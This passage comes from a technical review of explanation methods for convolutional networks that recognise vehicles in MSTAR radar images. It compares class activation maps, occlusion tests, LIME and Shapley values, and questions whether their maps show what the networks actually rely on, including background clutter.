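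The formula has a simpler form. Ĩ is the same for every feature map and ordinary enlargement is linear, so both can move outside the sum:

H = Up(Ĩ ∘ Σₖ αₖ Ãₖ)

The sum on the right is an ordinary class activation map made from rescaled feature maps. Self-Matching CAM therefore multiplies an ordinary map by a small copy of the chip, much as Input×Gradient multiplies a gradient map by the pixel values. If the ordinary map had the same value everywhere, the result would be a picture of the chip.

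The multiplication can reverse the order of importance, as these invented values show:

| Pixel | Brightness in the chip | Ordinary map | Self-Matching CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner on the vehicle | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Radar shadow | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

The ordinary map ranks the shadow first and the vehicle last, and the multiplied map does the opposite. A multiplied map can almost never highlight radar shadow, however much the network depends on it.

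*SC-SM CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2021) is a faster version of Self-Matching CAM, published later the same year. Self-Matching CAM multiplies each feature map in the network's last layer by the chip, and there are often hundreds of maps. *SC-SM CAM* first groups similar maps by spectral clustering. It measures the distance between every two maps, links each map to its nearest neighbours, and finds the groups using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes these links. It then adds up the maps in each group and multiplies only the sums by the chip.

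With four groups, the time per chip fell from 0.863 to 0.449 seconds. A cruder version, G-SM-CAM, groups feature maps by their order in the layer and took 0.068 seconds. The simpler form of the formula suggests another way to save time, because adding up the weighted feature maps first and multiplying once gives exactly the same map as Self-Matching CAM.

MS-CAM, which *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* introduced in December 2025, keeps the multiplication but adds a weight for every cell. With S as the class score, it calculates

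Bₖ = max(0, ∂S/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ

L = s(max(0, Σₖ αₖ Up(Ĩ ∘ s(Up(Bₖ)))))

where s rescales values to between 0 and 1. The channel weight αₖ can be Grad-CAM's average gradient or come from another method.

The first line corrects a fault of Grad-CAM by multiplying each cell by its own derivative, much as HiResCAM does. This correction doesn't depend on the chip's brightness. The second line then multiplies the result by the chip, as Self-Matching CAM does, so either step could be the reason for a cleaner map.

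The MS-CAM study used satellite images of aircraft and three kinds of ship, not vehicle chips, and compared the maps of 14 images by eye. It found that MS-CAM covered the targets almost completely and brought out details such as the pipelines on oil tankers. That level of detail is suspicious because the study's network, ResNet-50, reduces a 512-pixel image to a final grid of 16 by 16, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the maps came from the last layer, as they did in the study's localisation test, any finer detail must have come from the image itself.

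### Weighting the feature maps with clutter-like noise

SCC-CAM doesn't multiply its final map by the chip. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, add noise to the whole chip and strengthen it step by step until the network names a different class or the noise reaches a set limit. They then compare the activation aₖ of each feature map on the original chip x and the noisy chip x*:

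cₖ = (aₖ(x) − aₖ(x*)) / aₖ(x)

The values cₖ, rescaled to between 0 and 1, are the weights in an ordinary class activation map. The feature maps that the noise has weakened most by the time the decision flips therefore get the largest weights. For one chip, a VGG-16 network's decision flipped at a noise strength of 45. Before the flip, the highlighted area shrank towards the vehicle, and with still more noise it disappeared.

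The noise follows a Rayleigh distribution, a common model for the brightness of radar clutter. Cui and colleagues say that adding it leaves the chip's distribution unchanged, which should stop the disturbance from spreading misleadingly through the network. However, adding brightness values does change the distribution. In Rayleigh clutter the standard deviation is 52% of the mean, but in the sum of two independent, equally strong Rayleigh images it is 37%. Preserving the distribution would require adding complex-valued echoes before calculating their brightness. The method still works for setting weights, but its noise is less like natural clutter than intended.

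The noise covers vehicle and ground alike, so the weights contain no information about location. The location information comes from the feature maps, which have their usual coarse grid. However, the map can highlight dark areas. For one MSTAR chip, SCC-CAM marked both the whole vehicle and its shadow. On VGG-16 and a small network that Cui and colleagues built, it concentrated on the target, while on ResNet-18 it also covered the shadow and the surrounding ground. These differences may arise because the networks use different regions, but a coarser grid could also cause them.

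### Why covering the vehicle is the wrong measure

Feng, Ji and colleagues scored their maps by overlap with the vehicle. They outlined the vehicle by hand in ten chips and divided the area inside both the outline and the highlighted region by the area inside either one, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Average overlap over the ten chips |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 |
| Self-Matching CAM | 0.47 |
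| G-SM-CAM | 0.57 |
| SC-SM CAM | 0.63 |

Feng, Ji and colleagues say that G-SM-CAM sacrifices visual quality for speed, but it beat Self-Matching CAM on nine of the ten chips. The difference between Grad-CAM and the three methods that multiply by the chip is more striking.

That gap could exist even if the maps contained no information about the network. The brightest pixels of an MSTAR chip lie mostly on the vehicle, so marking them would also produce a good overlap. Feng, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that simple edge detection might outline the target, but they left such methods out of their comparison because these have no connection to the network's feature maps. That independence would have made them a useful control, because if brightness alone scored as well as Self-Matching CAM, the score would not be evidence about the network.

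Overlap also penalises correct maps of networks that rely on clutter. The network of Belloni and colleagues failed on most 2S1 chips once they blackened the clutter. If it recognised the 2S1 by the surrounding grass, a correct map would highlight the grass and score close to 0. A method that outlined the vehicle in every chip would score close to 1, so researchers who choose between methods by overlap would pick it, even though its maps would not show that the network relied on the grass.

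The localisation test of MS-CAM has the same weakness. It draws a box around the largest connected highlighted area and checks whether the box fits the target. A threshold at 45% of the map's maximum worked well for one image, while 30% let in too much background, and the best threshold varied between images. The test helps to judge MS-CAM as a way of finding ships without drawing boxes for training, but it cannot show which pixels the network used to tell an oil tanker from a container ship, and the study reports no test that could.

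Overlap would be a reasonable measure if researchers already knew that the network used only the vehicle, but for MSTAR, the maps are meant to show whether it does.

### Tests that involve the network

Some of the tests feed altered chips back into the network. Feng, Zhu and colleagues hid all pixels where the map reached at least 0.8 of its maximum and recorded the relative fall in the network's confidence in the class. In a second test, they kept only those pixels. With a good map, confidence should fall a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

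| Method | Fall with the highlighted area hidden | Fall with only the highlighted area kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 0.492 | 0.581 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.476 | 0.417 |
| Score-CAM | 0.998 | 0.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.965 | 0.643 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.963 | 0.576 |
| Self-Matching CAM | 0.968 | 0.002 |

The last figure, a 0.2% loss of confidence, conflicts with another result for the same network. When Feng, Zhu and colleagues gave the network chips with only the highlighted areas kept, it could not classify them, whichever method had chosen the areas. A network that loses so little confidence should still classify nearly all the vehicles correctly. Without this conflict, the figure would be strong evidence that the highlighted pixels are sufficient for the network.

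The printed formulas add to the doubt because they swap the masks for the two tests, so the test that should hide the highlighted pixels keeps them. This is probably a misprint, as Feng, Ji and colleagues describe the masks correctly. But if the software followed the printed formulas, the two columns would be swapped. Hiding the highlighted pixels would then have made almost no difference, and the failed classification would no longer be puzzling.

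Feng, Zhu and colleagues instead suspect that the original network failed because it had learned "coincident" information unrelated to the target. If they are right, their neat maps of the vehicle misrepresent what that network uses. The failure could also have been caused by the black surroundings, which were absent from the network's training images.

A second AlexNet, trained on chips that Self-Matching CAM had masked, exceeded 95% accuracy on both masked and full chips. This shows that the masked chips contain enough information for classification, but not that the first network used that information. Self-Matching CAM also highlighted the target in two VGG networks, but Feng, Zhu and colleagues left out the maps of a ResNet-50 that reached only 72.8%, considering them less convincing. Those maps would have been useful, because a neat outline from a poorly trained network would suggest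 that the outline comes from the chip.

Feng, Ji and colleagues used an insertion check, which starts with a black image and restores the pixels in order of their map values. They scored how well the network separated the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score peaked at 0.906 with 15% of the pixels restored for SC-SM CAM, and at 0.803 with 30% for Self-Matching CAM. This check is better than measuring the map's overlap with the vehicle, because it uses the network's output and doesn't require the map to cover the vehicle. However, restoring the pixels in order of brightness might do just as well, and they didn't try it. The scores were also erratic, and for SC-SM CAM they fell to 0.267 at 60% and rose to 0.886 at 80%. They attribute the dip to strange edges in the partly restored images. If so, the check partly measures how the network performs on such images.

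The tests of SCC-CAM avoid part of the objection. Cui and colleagues, too, kept only the highlighted area, but they explicitly defined it by the map rather than the vehicle's outline, so a correct map of a network that relies on clutter could score well. They also trained new networks on the highlighted areas and tested them on full chips.

| Network | Fall in confidence, Score-CAM | Fall in confidence, SCC-CAM | Retrained accuracy, Score-CAM | Retrained accuracy, SCC-CAM |
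|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.0% | 57.2% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.9% | 52.8% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Their own small network | 43.3% | 42.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% |

SCC-CAM does better in every row, but only by one to three percentage points. Even with SCC-CAM, the networks lose about half of their confidence when they see only the highlighted areas, so these areas are far from sufficient on their own. The retrained accuracies again measure what information is available in the areas.

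Because a map that highlights the whole chip would cause no fall in confidence, Cui and colleagues also multiply the fall by the highlighted share of the chip. Lower scores are better, and on VGG-16 SCC-CAM scores 4.8%, compared with 5.7% for Score-CAM. However, this correction favors small maps too strongly. A map that marks one useless pixel of a 128-by-128 chip might lose all of the confidence but would score about 0.006%, far better than any of the real methods.

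Li, Chen and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a map can show more than the image itself. Their CS-CAM combines channel and cell weights, as MS-CAM does, but omits the final multiplication by the chip. When they replaced the learned weights of a VGG-16 with random ones, layer by layer, the maps deteriorated, which would not happen if the maps were copies of the chip. They also drew maps of one BTR60 chip for several classes. The maps for two other armoured vehicles, the BRDM2 and the BTR70, highlighted the target, the map for the ZSU-23/4 highlighted the background, and the map for the D7 bulldozer was blank. Multiplying by the chip could not produce these differences, because the chip was the same each time.

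Li, Chen and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the network had learned to distinguish the classes. The ZSU-23/4 map might also mean that the network associates some kinds of ground with that vehicle. A method that suppresses dim pixels would make such an association harder to see.

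## Hiding parts of the image from a trained network

In an occlusion test, a researcher hides part of a chip, runs the trained network on the rest and records how the output changes. This measures the network's response directly, whereas gradient maps and class activation maps use a formula to turn the network's internal values into a picture, and the formula can put the highlights in the wrong place. However, an occlusion test measures the response to an altered chip, which the network may handle differently from an intact one.

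### A square that moves across the image

The test comes from work on photographs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings, which is also the question about MSTAR. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the full image x and record the probability f(x) that it gives to the correct class.
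2. Cover a small square with a fill value, such as grey or black, and run the network again.
3. Record the fall in probability at the position of the square.
4. Move the square by a few pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

If xⱼ is the image with square j covered, the value of the map at that position is

Oⱼ = f(x) − f(xⱼ)

A positive value means that the covered area supported the class, and a negative value means that the network became more confident without it. In the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that areas with negative values may contain signs of a different class. Some versions, such as the one in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), divide the fall in probability by the original probability, so that a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as much as one from 1 to 0.5.

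Zeiler and Fergus also recorded which class the network predicted instead of the correct one. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Knowing the wrong predictions would make the radar results below much easier to interpret, but radar studies often report only accuracy.

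When a network assigns one class a probability near 100%, even a large change in its scores may barely change that probability. With two classes and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, a score lead of 10 gives a probability of 99.995%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. A covering square that halves the lead from 10 to 5 therefore lowers the probability by less than one percentage point and hardly appears on the map. Recording the difference between the two scores instead avoids this problem.

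The size of the square sets the level of detail in the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on photographs and preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. Schlegel and Hänsch, in *Survey of Perturbation Approaches for Explainable ML*, varied the size on radar images of floods. Squares of 128 pixels covered a quarter of the image and had a large effect that could not be traced to any particular structure. Squares of 8 pixels gave detailed maps with very small values, perhaps because the network interpolated across the gaps. The maps also changed strongly with the fill value, and they concluded that this inconsistency makes the explanations hard to trust.

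Su, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification*, found occlusion maps to be relatively stable. They compared eight attribution methods on a ResNet-101 that sorted satellite radar images of Chinese cities into ten types of urban area. They disturbed each image slightly and measured the largest change in the attribution map. For one polarisation, the change was 0.018 for occlusion (using a 15-pixel square moved in steps of 5) and 0.453 for Grad-CAM. They call occlusion the most reliable of the eight, though too coarse to show detail. However, stability is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a blank map would also never change.

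### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many areas at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the outputs. For an image, LIME proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Choose at random which superpixels to hide. Write zₖ = 1 if superpixel k stays visible and zₖ = 0 if not.
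3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability f(z) of the class in question.
4. Repeat this many times with new random choices.
5. Fit a simple formula to the recorded outputs, g(z) = w₀ + Σₖ wₖzₖ.

The fit chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the altered image and the original grows, so lightly altered images count more. The weight wₖ estimates how much the probability rises when superpixel k is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues usually keep only a few superpixels, because people cannot make sense of hundreds of weights.

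*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) lists up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 altered copies as typical settings for photographs. Each superpixel has a 70% chance of staying visible, so an average copy of an image with 150 superpixels lacks 45 of them. The same study notes that the weights are meaningful only if the simple formula approximates the network well. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that a network may be too far from linear even close to the original image, and they suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. Two runs also hide different random combinations of superpixels, which adds to the uncertainty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such uncertainty in LIME.

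Radar images make the first step harder. Programs that find superpixels look for patches of similar brightness, so speckle makes the borders on grass somewhat arbitrary, and a superpixel at the edge of a vehicle can include target returns, shadow and clutter. Masks such as SARbake's would give cleaner regions. The usual filling is also awkward for radar images. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), LIME by default paints a hidden superpixel in its own average colour. A hidden corner would therefore remain a bright patch, and hidden grass would lose its speckle but keep its average brightness, which may be what reveals the class.

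Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example closely resembles the MSTAR problem. As Belloni and colleagues describe it, a network trained on biased photographs could tell wolves from huskies by the snow or grass around them. LIME can reveal such a shortcut because the snow forms large, uniform superpixels.

The first MSTAR studies with explanations of this kind used them to illustrate a working classifier. Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi (2020) tried several convolutional networks in *Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images*, reached 98.78% accuracy and outlined the region of interest in test chips. They present the result as a robust prototype of a transparent system. An outline may help an operator spot an absurd decision, but it cannot prove that the network would fail without the outlined region or succeed on that region alone.

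Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, turned LIME's output into a number that an operator can read next to the classification score. They used it to examine how target features and irrelevant background correlations affect a network's results on MSTAR, and to help a network learn new vehicle types without forgetting the old ones. A second classifier, Openmax, flagged chips of unknown vehicles, and the network then trained on these and a few old examples selected using the LIME measure. This selection improved performance, which is a practical argument for the measure, but a selection rule can be useful even if it doesn't correctly locate what the network relies on.

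### Blacking out the vehicle, its shadow or the ground

Belloni and colleagues hid regions with a physical meaning instead of squares or superpixels. Their study, published online in October 2020, remains one of the most detailed occlusion studies of MSTAR, although its network is now old. They took an AlexNet already trained on photographs, replaced its last layer and trained it further on MSTAR. They used a lower learning rate for the layers before the fourth convolutional layer, to preserve what those layers had learned from photographs. They also shifted each chip at random every time it was used in training. The network classified 98.17% of the intact test chips correctly.

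They then used the SARbake masks to black out one or two of the three regions (target, shadow and clutter) in every test chip, and ran the same network again without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of chips that it still classified correctly. Each heading lists the regions left visible.

| Class | All three | Target | Shadow | Clutter | Target and shadow | Target and clutter | Shadow and clutter |
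|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 97 | 5 |
| BMP2 | 96 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 60 | 29 |
| BRDM2 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 9 | 13 | 88 |
| BTR60 | 97 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 44 | 5 |
| BTR70 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 70 | 5 | 98 | 29 |
| D7 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 0 | 87 | 15 | 0 |
| T62 | 99 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 60 | 1 |
| T72 | 97 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 94 | 0 |
| ZIL131 | 97 | 36 | 48 | 97 | 34 | 74 | 97 |
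| ZSU-23/4 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 99 | 72 | 4 |
| All chips | 98 | 34 | 16 | 23 | 33 | 65 | 27 |

In the bottom row, blacking out the vehicle reduced accuracy to 27%, and blacking out the clutter reduced it nearly as much, to 33%. Blacking out the shadow had the smallest effect, leaving accuracy at 65%.

Few classes were close to these averages. With only the target visible, the network recognised 34% of all chips, but 99% of the ZSU-23/4s, 88% of the D7s and no more than 36% of any other class. The 16% for shadow alone comes mostly from the D7 (80%) and the ZIL131 (48%). The 23% for clutter alone comes mostly from the ZIL131 (97%), the BTR70 (70%) and the BRDM2 (37%), while the D7, T62 and T72 scored zero.

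For several classes, the network needed a combination of image regions. It recognised 94% of the T72s from target and clutter together, but only 16% from the target alone and none from the clutter alone. More surprisingly, blacking out the BRDM2 lowered its recognition rate by 11 percentage points, while blacking out its shadow lowered it by 86.

Belloni and colleagues conclude that the network mostly ignores the shadow, which they consider essential for only two of the ten classes. The table supports this only in the sense that the shadow is rarely sufficient, since the network recognizes few classes from it alone. Removing the shadow lowers accuracy by at least 23 percentage points for seven of the ten classes, as they note, so the table does not show that the shadow is unnecessary. These losses are surprisingly large, because a shadow is already dark and blackening it changes the chip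 less than blackening the vehicle or the ground. Some of the loss may come from the black fill rather than the missing information, and Belloni and colleagues suggest filling hidden regions with realistic clutter in future.

High scores on a single region can also mislead, because a network must assign every chip to one of the ten classes, even if the chip contains nothing it can recognise. A network that labelled every clutter-only chip "ZIL131" would score 100% on that class without recognising anything. This network misclassified 77% of the clutter-only chips, so many of them may have received that label. Belloni and colleagues mention the possibility that the network defaults to ZIL131 when it is uncertain. Its 97% score on ZIL131 chips showing only clutter is therefore weak evidence of a background shortcut for this class.

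The black surroundings may also have led the network to label chips "D7". It recognised 80 to 88% of the D7s when the surroundings were black, whether the chip showed the vehicle, its shadow or both, but at most 15% when the clutter was visible and some other region was hidden. If the black surroundings did prompt the label, the shape of the bulldozer's shadow contributed little to the 80% score on shadow alone. The target's role is clearer for the ZSU-23/4. The network recognised at least 72% of these vehicles whenever the target was visible and 4% whenever it was hidden. Even so, a bright cluster on a black field might be enough to produce the label "ZSU-23/4".

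A count of the wrong answers would show whether the network really recognised the D7's shadow. It did if it labelled only a few shadow-only chips of other classes as "D7". This table, like other published tables that give only the share of correct answers for each class, does not include that count.

The BTR70 offers better evidence of a shortcut. Its 70% score on clutter alone probably doesn't come from a default answer. That would require many false "BTR70" answers, but the network gives only one answer per chip, and ZIL131 already looks like the default for these chips. Belloni and colleagues attribute the BTR70 result to the correlation between MSTAR's training and test backgrounds. Yet adding the real shadow back to the clutter lowered the score from 70% to 29%, so the network did not rely on the clutter alone.

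### Classification maps

To find out which parts of a vehicle matter, Belloni and colleagues extended the moving square from single images to groups of images. They first aligned the MSTAR chips, centring each vehicle using its mask and rotating the chip until the vehicle faced right. Because alignment changes the images, they trained separate networks on the aligned chips. The better one reached 98.47%.

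They then placed a black square of 11 by 11 pixels at the same position in every chip of a group, such as all the T72s. They assigned the share of chips that the network still classified correctly to the 5-by-5-pixel area at the center of the square. They moved the square by 5 pixels and repeated the process until the map was complete. Dark areas in this classification map are regions the network relied on, because covering them lowered the share of correct classifications.

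At MSTAR's pixel spacing, the square is about 2.2 metres wide and covers roughly a fifth of a tank. A 128-pixel chip has room for 24 by 24 positions, so each chip requires 576 runs of the network, which takes little computation for a network as small as AlexNet.

Working with a group of chips removes some of the quirks of single chips, but it also hides some effects. The map records only changed answers, so if covering a square lowers the network's confidence from 99% to 60% but the answer stays correct, the map doesn't show it. Aligning the chips also rotates the radar's direction, so the shadows of a group of T72s point in all directions and a map for the class cannot isolate the shadow's contribution.

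For the 2S1, BMP2, T72 and ZSU-23/4, the darkest area lay slightly behind the middle of the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues identify this area as the vehicle's highest part, which is the turret on the tanks. Layover does not affect this identification, because at the test angle of 15 degrees it moves the returns from a point 2.5 metres up by only about 0.7 metres, far less than the width of the square. The cabin of the D7 stood out in the same way, but the T62 did not follow the pattern of the other tanks. The front end mattered for the 2S1, BTR60, T62 and ZSU-23/4, as did the blade of the D7.

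On the maps of the BRDM2 and the BTR70, the vehicle was brighter than the ground around it, meaning that covering part of the vehicle did less harm than covering part of the background. This fits the region test, where the same two classes still scored 88% on shadow and clutter and 70% on clutter alone. The two tests used separately trained networks, so their agreement makes it more likely that networks use the background as a shortcut for recognizing these classes.

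Belloni and colleagues also grouped the chips by the direction the vehicle faced relative to the radar, in five ranges of 72 degrees. The critical area included the side facing the radar in four of the five maps, and the rear part with the turrets and cabins in all five. The method itself partly explains the first finding, because the side facing the radar is usually the brightest and a black square changes bright pixels most. The second finding is more informative, because the turret area stayed critical even when it was not on the side facing the radar.

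Orientation also seems to affect which filters in the network respond most strongly. In a different analysis, Belloni and colleagues listed the 20 filters that responded most strongly to each chip and compared these lists between groups of chips. On MSTAR, the lists differed up to eight times as much between groups with different orientations as between random groups, although the network had not been trained to distinguish orientations.

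### Shifted training images and the plastic models

Belloni and colleagues made the same maps for a network trained without data augmentation, which for the aligned MSTAR chips meant adding randomly shifted copies of the training images. Without augmentation, accuracy fell from 98.47% to 95.12%, and the critical areas became larger and more blurred. The network also seemed to rely more on the background than on the vehicle for the 2S1, BRDM2, BTR70 and ZIL131.

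Belloni and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes a network easier to explain as well as more accurate. A possible reason is that AlexNet's fully connected layers give every position its own weights, so a network trained on images with the ground always in the same place can memorise a patch of it. Shifting the chips makes this harder. But they compared only one network of each kind, and two networks trained the same way might also have produced different maps. A map that centres on the turret is also not necessarily more faithful to its network than a blurred one, which may correctly show that its network uses many areas a little.

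They also made maps for MGTD, the laboratory dataset of three scale models. Here augmentation included shifts and artificial radar noise, and the noisy images made up 80% of the training data. Augmentation raised accuracy on the rotated chips from 67.00% to 91.32%, a far larger gain than on MSTAR. The laboratory background differed between training and test images, so relying on it would not have helped the network. The 91.32% accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than any of the maps that the network recognised the scale models.

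| Model | Critical areas with augmentation | Critical areas without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| BMP1 | Sides | Rear |
| T64 | Centre | Sides and centre |
| T72 | Front and rear | Front |

The sides facing the radar were critical again, but the turret was no longer a common focus. Belloni and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model turrets are plastic and round, so they send less energy back to the radar than flat metal plates would, and the depression angles differ from MSTAR's. The design of the dataset may also have contributed. The turrets pointed 45 or 90 degrees to either side in the training images, but straight ahead or 30 degrees to the side in the test images, so a network could hardly rely on how a turret looked in positions it had never seen.

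The network trained on MGTD without augmentation also used parts of the background for one range of orientations. Belloni and colleagues could not determine whether it had picked up a correlation or multipath echoes from the model target.

### When either of two places is enough

The classification map of the ZIL131 showed no critical area. One possibility is that "ZIL131" is the network's default answer. Belloni and colleagues offer another explanation, which applies to every occlusion test. The truck is one of the longest vehicles in MSTAR, and features at several places along it may each be enough to identify it. Hiding one of them would then not change the classification, because the others remain visible.

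If a network can recognise a truck from either the cab or the cargo bed, covering one leaves the other visible, so the occlusion map is blank even though the network depends entirely on these two regions. If the network needs both, covering either one makes recognition fail, so each region appears to account for the whole score.

LIME handles this case better because it sometimes hides both places together. The table gives each place's value if the network outputs 1 when it recognises the truck and 0 when it does not. The LIME values are for an unlimited number of altered copies, all weighted equally.

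| Method | Cab or bed is enough | Cab and bed are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion test, one place at a time | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, each place visible 70% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| LIME, each place visible 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, LIME identifies both places but cannot distinguish a network for which either place is enough from one that needs both. The fitted formula is off by 0.25 for every combination, so the fit error is worth reporting. In the other rows, the result depends on how much of the image the researcher hides.

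Redundancy probably affects clutter more than the vehicle. A turret occurs once in a chip, but similar grass covers much of the area around it. An 11-by-11-pixel square hides only 0.7% of a 128-pixel chip, so the network can still use the rest of the grass. Shaya showed how widely the information is spread by training a small network on only an 8-pixel-wide frame of ground at the edge of MSTAR chips. It still classified 40% of them correctly. A moving square will therefore tend to make the vehicle seem critical and the ground unimportant, even for a network that relies heavily on the ground. This may explain why the network of Belloni and colleagues lost two thirds of its accuracy without clutter, while most of their classification maps highlighted turrets and front ends.

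LIME can also hide the role of the grass when only the strongest superpixels are shown. A chip might have 60 superpixels of grass, each with a weight of 0.01, and three on the vehicle, each with a weight of 0.1. The grass contributes twice as much as the vehicle in total, but a picture of the three strongest superpixels shows only the vehicle. Adding up the weights within each mask would show the grass's larger total. This effect could have contributed to Panati and colleagues' finding, based on LIME and other methods, that clutter plays no role on MSTAR.

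Covering two squares at a time would reveal pairs of places that can substitute for each other. But 576 positions form 165,600 pairs, and each pair requires another run of the network for every chip. Testing pairs could also miss groups of three interchangeable places. Hiding a whole region is more practical because it removes all the similar patches of grass at once.

Regions can still replace one another, as with the D7. With the clutter blacked out, the network recognised 87% of the D7s from target and shadow, 88% from the target alone and 80% from the shadow alone, so neither region seemed to matter much. With the clutter visible, blacking out the target reduced recognition from 100% to 0%, and blacking out the shadow reduced it to 15%. How important the D7's shadow appears therefore depends on what else is hidden, and a fair estimate of its contribution has to take all combinations of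 hidden regions into account.

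## Dividing a network's score among target, shadow and clutter

The Shapley value combines conflicting occlusion results, such as those for the D7's shadow, into one number per region. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint gain among players. For a radar chip, the players are the target, shadow and clutter regions, and the gain is the network's output.

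### Averaging over every order

Imagine a chip with all three regions hidden. A researcher reveals them one at a time and notes how much the output changes at each step. The regions can appear in six different orders, and a region's Shapley value is the average change it causes over the six. Write T, S and C for target, shadow and clutter, v(TC) for the output when only target and clutter are visible, and v(∅) for the output when everything is hidden. The clutter's value is then

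φ(C) = 1/3 [v(C) − v(∅)] + 1/6 [v(TC) − v(T)] + 1/6 [v(SC) − v(S)] + 1/3 [v(TSC) − v(TS)]

Each weight is the fraction of the six orders in which clutter is added to a particular set of visible regions. Clutter comes first in two orders and last in two, so each of these cases has a weight of 1/3. It comes second after the target in one order and second after the shadow in another, so these cases have a weight of 1/6 each. With n regions, the weight is k!(n − k − 1)!/n! when k regions are already visible.

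Three regions require only eight runs of the network per chip. Treating every pixel as a player would require 2 to the power of 16,384 runs, so pixel-level methods such as SHAP have to estimate the values from a sample.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several desirable properties of the Shapley value. The regions' values add up to v(TSC) − v(∅), the difference in score between the full chip and the chip with all three regions hidden. A region that never changes the output gets zero, and two interchangeable regions get the same value. If the output is the sum of two functions, each region's value is the sum of its values for those functions. Once v is fixed, the Shapley value is the only division with all these properties, but they do not determine which v to use.

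For the truck with a cab and a cargo bed, the Shapley value gives each part 0.5, whether either part alone is enough or the network needs both. Like LIME with each part visible half of the time, the Shapley value credits both parts but does not distinguish the two cases.

### A worked example on MSTAR

Belloni and colleagues published the accuracy for seven of the eight combinations of visible regions but did not calculate Shapley values. The following figures are a new calculation from their results, with an assumed chance accuracy of 10% for the missing combination, completely black chips. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026), a study from another field, also uses classification accuracy as v and chance accuracy for the empty set.

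| When the region appears | Weight | Target | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | +24 | +6 | +13 |
| Second, after target | 1/6 | – | −1 | +31 |
| Second, after shadow | 1/6 | +17 | – | +11 |
| Second, after clutter | 1/6 | +42 | +4 | – |
| Last | 1/3 | +71 | +33 | +65 |
| **Shapley value** | | **41.5** | **13.5** | **33.0** |

The three values add up to 88 percentage points, the difference between 98% accuracy on full chips and the assumed 10%. The target accounts for 47% of this total, the shadow 15% and the clutter 38%. Most of the clutter's value comes from restoring it to a chip that already shows the target and shadow, which raises accuracy from 33% to 98%.

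The assumed 10% accuracy on black chips has little effect on the shares. Each additional point lowers every region's contribution by a third of a point, so an accuracy of 0% would give shares of 46%, 17% and 37%, and 20% would give 49%, 13% and 38%.

It matters much more for a single class. All black chips are identical, so the network must assign them all to the same class, which is right for chips from one class and wrong for chips from the other nine. The next table assumes that each class shown is among those nine.

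| Class | Target | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| BRDM2 | 1.7 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
| BTR70 | 30.8 | −5.7 | 74.8 |
| D7 | 66.3 | 54.8 | −21.2 |
| ZSU-23/4 | 91.8 | 10.3 | −3.2 |

The D7's clutter has a negative value because the network recognised this vehicle better in black surroundings. This may be because it labels mostly black chips "D7". If it also gives that label to a completely black chip, v(∅) is 100% and the three values become 33.0, 21.5 and −54.5, which add up to zero. The D7's values therefore probably reflect the effect of the black fill more than how the network recognises bulldozers.

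### How pairs of regions work together

An interaction index separates the two cases that the Shapley value merges. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (2020) defines the interaction of a group of inputs as the reward the group earns together minus the sum of its members' separate values. For target and clutter in a three-region chip, the index that Li and colleagues use is the average of two terms:

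B(T, C) = 1/2 [v(TC) − v(T) − v(C) + v(∅)] + 1/2 [v(TSC) − v(TS) − v(SC) + v(S)]

The interaction term is positive if the regions contribute more to the score together than separately, and negative if one can replace the other. The truck has only two parts, so its only interaction term is +1 if the network needs both the cab and the bed and −1 if either is enough.

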